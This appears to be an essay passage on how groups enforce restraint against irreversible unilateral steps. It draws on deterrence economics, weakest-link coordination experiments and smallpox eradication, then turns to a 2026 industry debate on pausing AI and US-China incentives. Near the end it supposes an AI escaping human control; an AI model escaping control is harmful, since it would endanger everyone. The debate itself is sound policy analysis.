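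American AI policy offered an example of each approach in 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. That may be enough to make a company file a report, but not to give up a profitable release. The federal government chose prevention. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Such an order could not have recalled an open-weight model. The power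 to prevent releases can also grow. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis finds that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

### Which method suits which step

If a group could still repair the damage after someone defects, penalties are usually enough, and they leave people free to experiment. If it couldn't, the choice between punishment and prevention depends mainly on how long the defector's preparations take and whether anyone else would notice them.

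| Kind of step | Example | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is small or repairable, and the culprit can pay | A few balloons of sulphur dioxide | Liability or fines |
| The actor has to keep going for years | Large-scale sulphate cooling | Threats of sanctions, with counteraction in reserve |
| Small accidents usually come before a disaster | Some AI systems | Safety rules, plus damages for near misses |
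| One act is final, but the preparations are long and visible | A fast probe launch | Licences, inspection and interdiction, plus penalties for preparation |
| One act is final, and the preparations are short or easy to hide | A radio message to extraterrestrials | Limits on access to equipment |

Penalties for preparation both deter and prevent defection. They apply while the defector can still be punished and has not yet gained anything. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing failed attempts raises the chance of a penalty and costs less than catching more of the people who succeed.

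In the earlier example, a company expected to gain $10 million and had a one in four chance of capture. If investigators catch it only after the act, it keeps the gain, and the fine has to exceed $40 million. If they catch it during the preparations and stop the step, it loses the gain as well. The deterrence condition becomes

d × S > (1 − d) × G

and the fine has to exceed only $30 million. With a 90% chance of capture, it would have to exceed only about $1.1 million. A convinced altruist might ignore even a huge fine, but investigators who caught nine attempts out of ten would still stop nine out of ten.

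Punishing the act instead of the harm also deters people with less to lose. Shavell takes an act that has a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of harm and is worth $50 to the person who does it. Punishing only actual harm deters only people with at least $500, while punishing every such act deters anyone with at least $50. Where courts know how likely an attempt was to succeed, Shavell would base the penalty on the harm it could have done.

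Deciding what counts as preparation is hard, because parts of a probe launcher might also be useful for astronomy or ordinary space travel. Shavell observes that regulators do best with things they can easily check, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and worse with details such as how much wood it keeps in the basement. A law against unregistered launchers above a certain power would be easier to enforce fairly than a law against planning to use one. Anyone with a legitimate purpose could register and accept inspections.

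Shavell also favours larger rewards for people who report violations, especially those inside organizations. If 200 people work on a secret launcher and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse then helps maintain the restraint, since one informer is enough to expose the project, and inspectors can check whether the launcher exists. But somebody working alone has no colleagues to report them, so if one person could ever build a launcher in a garage, the group would have to rely on controlling the parts.

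## Bringing the least committed party up to the common standard

Some of the parties that inspectors watch would gladly hold off without being inspected if they trusted the others to do the same, or if they could afford to. Reassuring or helping them is usually cheaper than policing them, but the group first has to find out who is least committed and why.

### The island and its dikes

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, imagines Anarchia, a low, round island with no government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. In a storm, the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody. If nine citizens build dikes three metres high and the tenth builds one only a metre high, the island is protected against just one metre of water, and the nine have wasted most of their work.

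Protection of this kind is a weakest-link public good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the smallest contribution. Some other shared benefits depend on total effort, so a tonne of carbon that one country doesn't emit helps as much as a tonne from any other. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer imagines missile batteries around a city, all firing at a single incoming missile, which only one of them has to hit.

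Free riding is tempting with a total-effort good such as emission cuts, and more tempting with a best-shot good such as missile defence, because once one battery is good enough the others add little. It is less tempting with a weakest-link good such as the dikes around Hirshleifer's imaginary island of Anarchia, because a citizen who skimps on the lowest dike floods his own land too. Hirshleifer shows that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than total-effort goods, and best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute one after another under each rule in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed this.

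A probe launch follows the best-shot rule, so restraint from launching is a weakest-link good.

The citizen with the lowest dike may be too poor to build a higher one, or may expect a neighbour's dike to fail anyway. He may live on a hill and have little to lose. He may believe that a flood would be good for the soil.

### Why one doubtful neighbour is enough

Economists study the citizen who doubts his neighbours with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will choose. In the best-known version, from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, a player earns this many dollars in each round:

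0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 5, each player earns $1.10. A player who drops to 4 saves 10 cents on effort but loses 20 cents because the group's lowest effort also drops. A player who rises to 6 pays 10 cents more and gets nothing for it. Nobody can gain by moving alone, so everyone choosing 5 is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing any other level from 1 to 7.

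Players earn the most, $1.30 each, when everyone chooses 7, compared with 70 cents each when everyone chooses 1. But 7 is the riskiest choice, because a player who chooses it earns only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents.

If a player thinks that the others will either all choose 7 or include somebody who chooses 1, choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only when the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but each of 15 partners has to be more than 95% likely to, because if each has a 5% chance of choosing 1, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, but here the players themselves fear it. Even if nobody is a laggard to begin with, players who expect one lower their own effort to protect themselves, and so become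 laggards.

### Large groups, pairs and groups that grow

Van Huyck and colleagues had seven groups of 14 to 16 people play this game for ten rounds. After each round, the players learned the lowest effort in their group. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1, but no group's lowest effort was above 4. The players who had chosen high efforts lost money and cut back. From the fourth round on, every group's lowest effort was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the players were choosing 1. They were earning about half of what they could have earned together.

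Pairs did much better. When the same two people played together repeatedly, nearly all of them soon settled on 7. Choices remained mixed when players met a new partner every round, so a small group seems to help most if its members get to know one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes these patterns to strategic uncertainty, the players' doubts about what the others would do.

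In some of the large groups, Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free. Within five rounds almost everyone chose 7. When effort cost money again, most players went back to 1. Choosing 7 when effort is free doesn't show that a person will choose it when effort costs money. For the same reason, a government that promises, before anyone can build a probe, not to launch one has shown little about what it will do later.

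In experiments published in 2006, the economist Roberto Weber grew large groups from small ones. Two people began playing, and others joined gradually until there were 12. The newcomers could see how the group had done so far. Groups that started with 12 members always failed to coordinate well, but some of those that grew slowly were still choosing high efforts when they reached 12. Growing slowly didn't work if the newcomers knew nothing of the group's history.

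A restraint could start in the same way, with a few governments that trust one another and a public record that later members can check. Weber's future members could do no harm before they joined, but a government that hasn't joined a ban on launching probes can still launch one. The group therefore has no protection against an irreversible step until every capable actor has joined.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, also in 2006, studied groups that had already failed. Four "employees" each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and earned

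200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the group)

The bonus rate B was 6 for the first ten rounds, and most groups fell to zero hours or close to it. Brandts and Cooper then raised it to 8, 10 or 14. Effort rose, but the large increases worked no better than the small ones. When they later reduced the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

That is surprising, because a larger bonus makes trusting the others much less risky. Consider an employee who is choosing between 0 and 40 hours and expects that either all the others will choose 40 or at least one will choose 0. At a bonus rate of 6, the employee needs to be 83% sure that the others will all choose 40. This falls to 63% at a rate of 8 and 36% at a rate of 14. The increase probably worked mainly as a signal that this was the moment to try again. If so, a group whose restraint has begun to slip may need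 only a modest new incentive, provided that everyone sees it at the same time.

The cost of effort also matters. Goeree and Holt found that players in small groups chose higher efforts when effort cost less, even though the equilibria were the same at either cost. All these players could recover from a bad round, but the parties to a collective restraint could not recover if it failed.

### Who paid to end smallpox

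Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, and the campaign succeeded. The disease could spread back into a country that had eliminated it, as it did from South Africa into Botswana, so no country was safe until all of them had eliminated it.

Rich countries had eliminated smallpox by 1967 but were still paying to keep it out. The disease killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing countries that year, according to Barrett's *Eradication versus control*. Those countries had a motive to eliminate it too. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, mostly from avoided infections, and the extra cost of eliminating the disease there was only about $17 million. India had tried on its own and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise.

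Rich countries supplied what was missing from the smallpox campaign, at a low price. International donors gave $98 million and the countries that still had smallpox spent $200 million, according to a case study by the Center for Global Development (CGD). *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria programmes could learn from smallpox, quotes the campaign's leader, Donald Henderson, as saying that with few exceptions those countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease.

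The donors got an excellent return. The United States saved about $150 million a year because it could stop vaccinating. Barrett values those savings at about $5 billion, at a discount rate of 3%, which is fifty times what the United States would have spent if it had paid the donors' whole share. He puts the ratio of benefits to costs for the world at about 450 to 1, though he had earlier put it at about 90 to 1 in *Global Disease Eradication*.

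Even so, the money nearly ran out. WHO approved the campaign's first budget by only two votes. For the first seven years, donors' cash contributions totaled less than $200,000 a year. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds this puzzling, since theory suggests the financing should not have been vulnerable to free riding.

Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarizes his explanation that each rich country expected another to pay, and no strong lobby pressed any government to do so. Eliminating smallpox was a weakest-link task, but several countries could have paid for the last eliminations, so each could leave it to the others. A group that may have to help its poorest member should therefore agree in advance who will pay.

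It helped that smallpox eradication suited rivals. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the United States and the Soviet Union led the campaign at the height of their competition for influence, partly because each wanted to show what it could do.

Barrett warns that other diseases may be harder to eradicate. As more countries vaccinate, the last one faces less risk of importing the disease, so eliminating it at home may no longer be worth the cost. Somebody then has to pay or compel that country to finish, and WHO has no power to punish a refusal. A restraint on settling space could have the same weakness, because a party that wants to claim space for itself gains most by launching when all its rivals have agreed not to.

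A restraint also has to be maintained indefinitely, whereas eradicating smallpox was such a bargain because the world could then stop vaccinating against it. Governments that guard launchers have to keep guarding them, and those that need help to do so will need it every year. Dismantling the launchers is closer to eradication, though somebody would still have to watch for new ones.

### A party that does not want the restraint

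The remedy depends on why a party is uncommitted. The minimum-effort game assumes that every player would prefer everyone to choose 7. A citizen who thinks floods are good for the soil has no such preference, and proof that all his neighbours have built high dikes won't make him build one. Likewise, someone convinced that settling the stars would benefit everyone won't hold back just because everyone else does.

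| Why the party is uncommitted | What may help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It fears that others will defect | Inspections, and promises that take effect together | A government that would stop a weapons programme if its rival did |
| It cannot afford to comply | Money, equipment and expertise | India and smallpox |
| It would gain from the step | Payments, or a change that makes the step less attractive | A hot country that wants more cooling than others do |
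| It believes the step is good for everyone | Evidence it trusts, a binding vote, joint control of the capability | A sincere enthusiast for settling the stars |

Offering a government an agreement with thorough inspections can help to show whether it refuses restraint out of fear or for another reason. A government that claims only to fear its rivals should be willing to join such an agreement. If it helps to design the inspections and still refuses, fear is probably not its main reason.

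A party can also be mistaken about the remedy. In 2003 leaders in northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination after hearing rumours that foreigners had contaminated the vaccine to make girls infertile. The state of Kano, which Barrett suggests may have been the least favourable place for eliminating polio, kept vaccination suspended for about a year, and the virus spread to some twenty countries that had been free of it. More money would not have helped, and Kano resumed vaccination with vaccine made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country that its leaders trusted more.

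Payments suit a party that understands the harm and wants to take the step anyway. In the Bologna cooling game, if the two teams keenest on cooling were producing all of it, reducing the total from 10 to the optimum of 6 would have cost them about 64 tokens a round together. The other four teams would have gained 160. Any payment between those amounts, fairly divided, would have left everybody better off, but most such payments fell through.

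A payment for restraint should come in instalments, since a party that gets everything at once can take the money and then act. Paying one party may also encourage others to threaten to defect so that they get paid too. Paying every capable actor that complies, including those that never threatened to defect, limits this incentive but quickly becomes expensive.

In the case of space settlement, a guaranteed share of the stars after the reflection might be a good incentive to wait. The offer would require little sacrifice, because waiting puts so little of the reachable region out of range. But a person who expects to die before receiving the share may not care about it, and a promise to divide up the galaxies would decide in advance one of the questions the reflection is meant to leave open.

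The group can also reduce how much of the step the party wants. *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2023) models countries that want more artificial cooling the further the world falls short of the best level of emission cuts. Halving the shortfall halves the cooling the free driver wants. This gives countries that fear too much cooling another reason to cut emissions, which McEvoy and colleagues call the anti-driver incentive. If it is strong enough, more countries join a climate agreement, and they cut emissions more, than if artificial cooling were impossible. The gains in the model are often small, though, because countries are still tempted to free ride on others' emission cuts.

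### The 2026 debate on pausing AI

In 2026 the companies building the most advanced AI publicly debated whether to hold back if others might not. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. It warned that one company slowing down alone could make things worse if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

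Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like that of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals, but made the other two depend on other companies and governments.

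The order makes sense for a group whose members fear one another, because evaluators inside a company can tell its rivals whether it is keeping a promise. Evaluators are also useful before any promise is made.

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Public agreement commits a company to little, however, and one that meant to keep racing would also have had good reason to agree. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

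In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticizes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about AI must stop regardless of what their rivals do. He would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he favors Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies get ahead and then pause together for as long as their lead lasts. During the pause they would use very advanced AI to study how to make AI safe, and they would release their own system just before a less careful company caught up. This plan depends on having a lead, which a company that has already stopped will not have.

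Plan C is itself a weakest-link arrangement. Suppose the second company is two months behind the first and the third is six months behind. The pause can last six months if the second company joins, but only two if it refuses. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by an AI company, makes a related case for protecting the leaders. It argues that safety precautions take resources a company can spare only if it is ahead, and that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

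In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a lone pause. Irving defends a pause that lapses if others do not follow. The company would stop research on new capabilities and move the staff to safety work and products, so that it could resume the research later. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for a whole industry.

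Some invented numbers show how much this changes the argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause. Humanity's chance of surviving is 80% with a global pause, 50% without one if the careful companies keep their lead, and 30% if they lose it. If the careful companies keep their lead, the overall chance of survival is 56%. If one of them stops for good and the group loses its lead, stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a global pause from 20% to at least 52%. If its pause lapses and lowers the chance of survival without a global pause only from 50% to 48%, raising the chance of a global pause to 25% is enough. Alexander's objection is therefore strong against a permanent stop but much weaker against a short one.

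A short pause may also achieve little. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, which he thinks would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

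Irving argues that a company's promise to pause only if its rivals do is no easier to obtain than a pause, because the company would have to decide whether its rivals had met the condition. A rival might announce a pause but keep running small experiments without disclosing them. Companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, so the promise could even be harder to obtain.

If a treaty states exactly who must ratify it before it takes effect, one party may be able to hold up everybody. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several never have. By requiring all 44, the treaty's supporters turned a weakest-link problem into a blocking case. The norm against testing did better than the treaty, since only North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in the 25 years after 1998.

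Other critics object to Plan C itself. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He concedes that extreme versions of stopping alone could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that Plan C and cruder calls for America to dominate AI both amount to racing ahead in the belief that one's own side is the good one.

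The unilateralist's curse supports Buterin on this point. If five companies each decide for themselves whether they are careful enough to build the most dangerous system first, the decision falls to the one most confident in its own care. Alexander can reply that somebody will build it anyway, so refusing only removes the more careful candidates. That reply is convincing only if the race cannot be stopped, and a company that profits from racing is poorly placed to judge that.

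### The United States and China

American companies could not pause for long on their own. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so China probably has to be part of any agreement. He proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

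In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The claim is most plausible if an AI that escaped human control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to anyone else, since a country gains little by winning a race to something it can't control.

Even then, each government has to trust the other. Suppose each values joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, both racing at 0 and holding back alone at −5. It should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 71% chance that the other will. If inspections reveal cheating early enough to cut the loss from holding back alone from 5 to 1, a 33% chance is enough. But if a government values racing alone at 12, more than joint restraint, no amount of trust will make it hold back. Amodei's supporters and critics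 disagree partly about whether China would prefer racing alone to joint restraint, and Chinese officials presumably ask the same question about the United States.

A country that promises restraint while it is weak may also break the promise once it is strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise would put its reputation at stake, but the country might stop caring about that if AI gave it overwhelming power, and new leaders might have different aims. Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", their term for measures that would make such a threat very difficult or impossible to carry out. They think a credible promise would be hard to make if American dominance were certain, and easier while rivals are still unsure of it.

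None of this would reassure someone who opposes even a joint pause. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause, so this may be humanity's best chance to build it. Someone who shares this view would object most to a pause that everyone observes.

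In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a pause is very unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology they badly want. Evidence on how often abandoned technologies come back might change the mind of wolajacy, who fears such a long pause, whereas a treaty with better inspections would make that outcome more likely. If someone with this fear ran a company able to build superintelligence, and the evidence didn't persuade them, the other parties would have to rely on binding votes, control of the computing hardware or the law.
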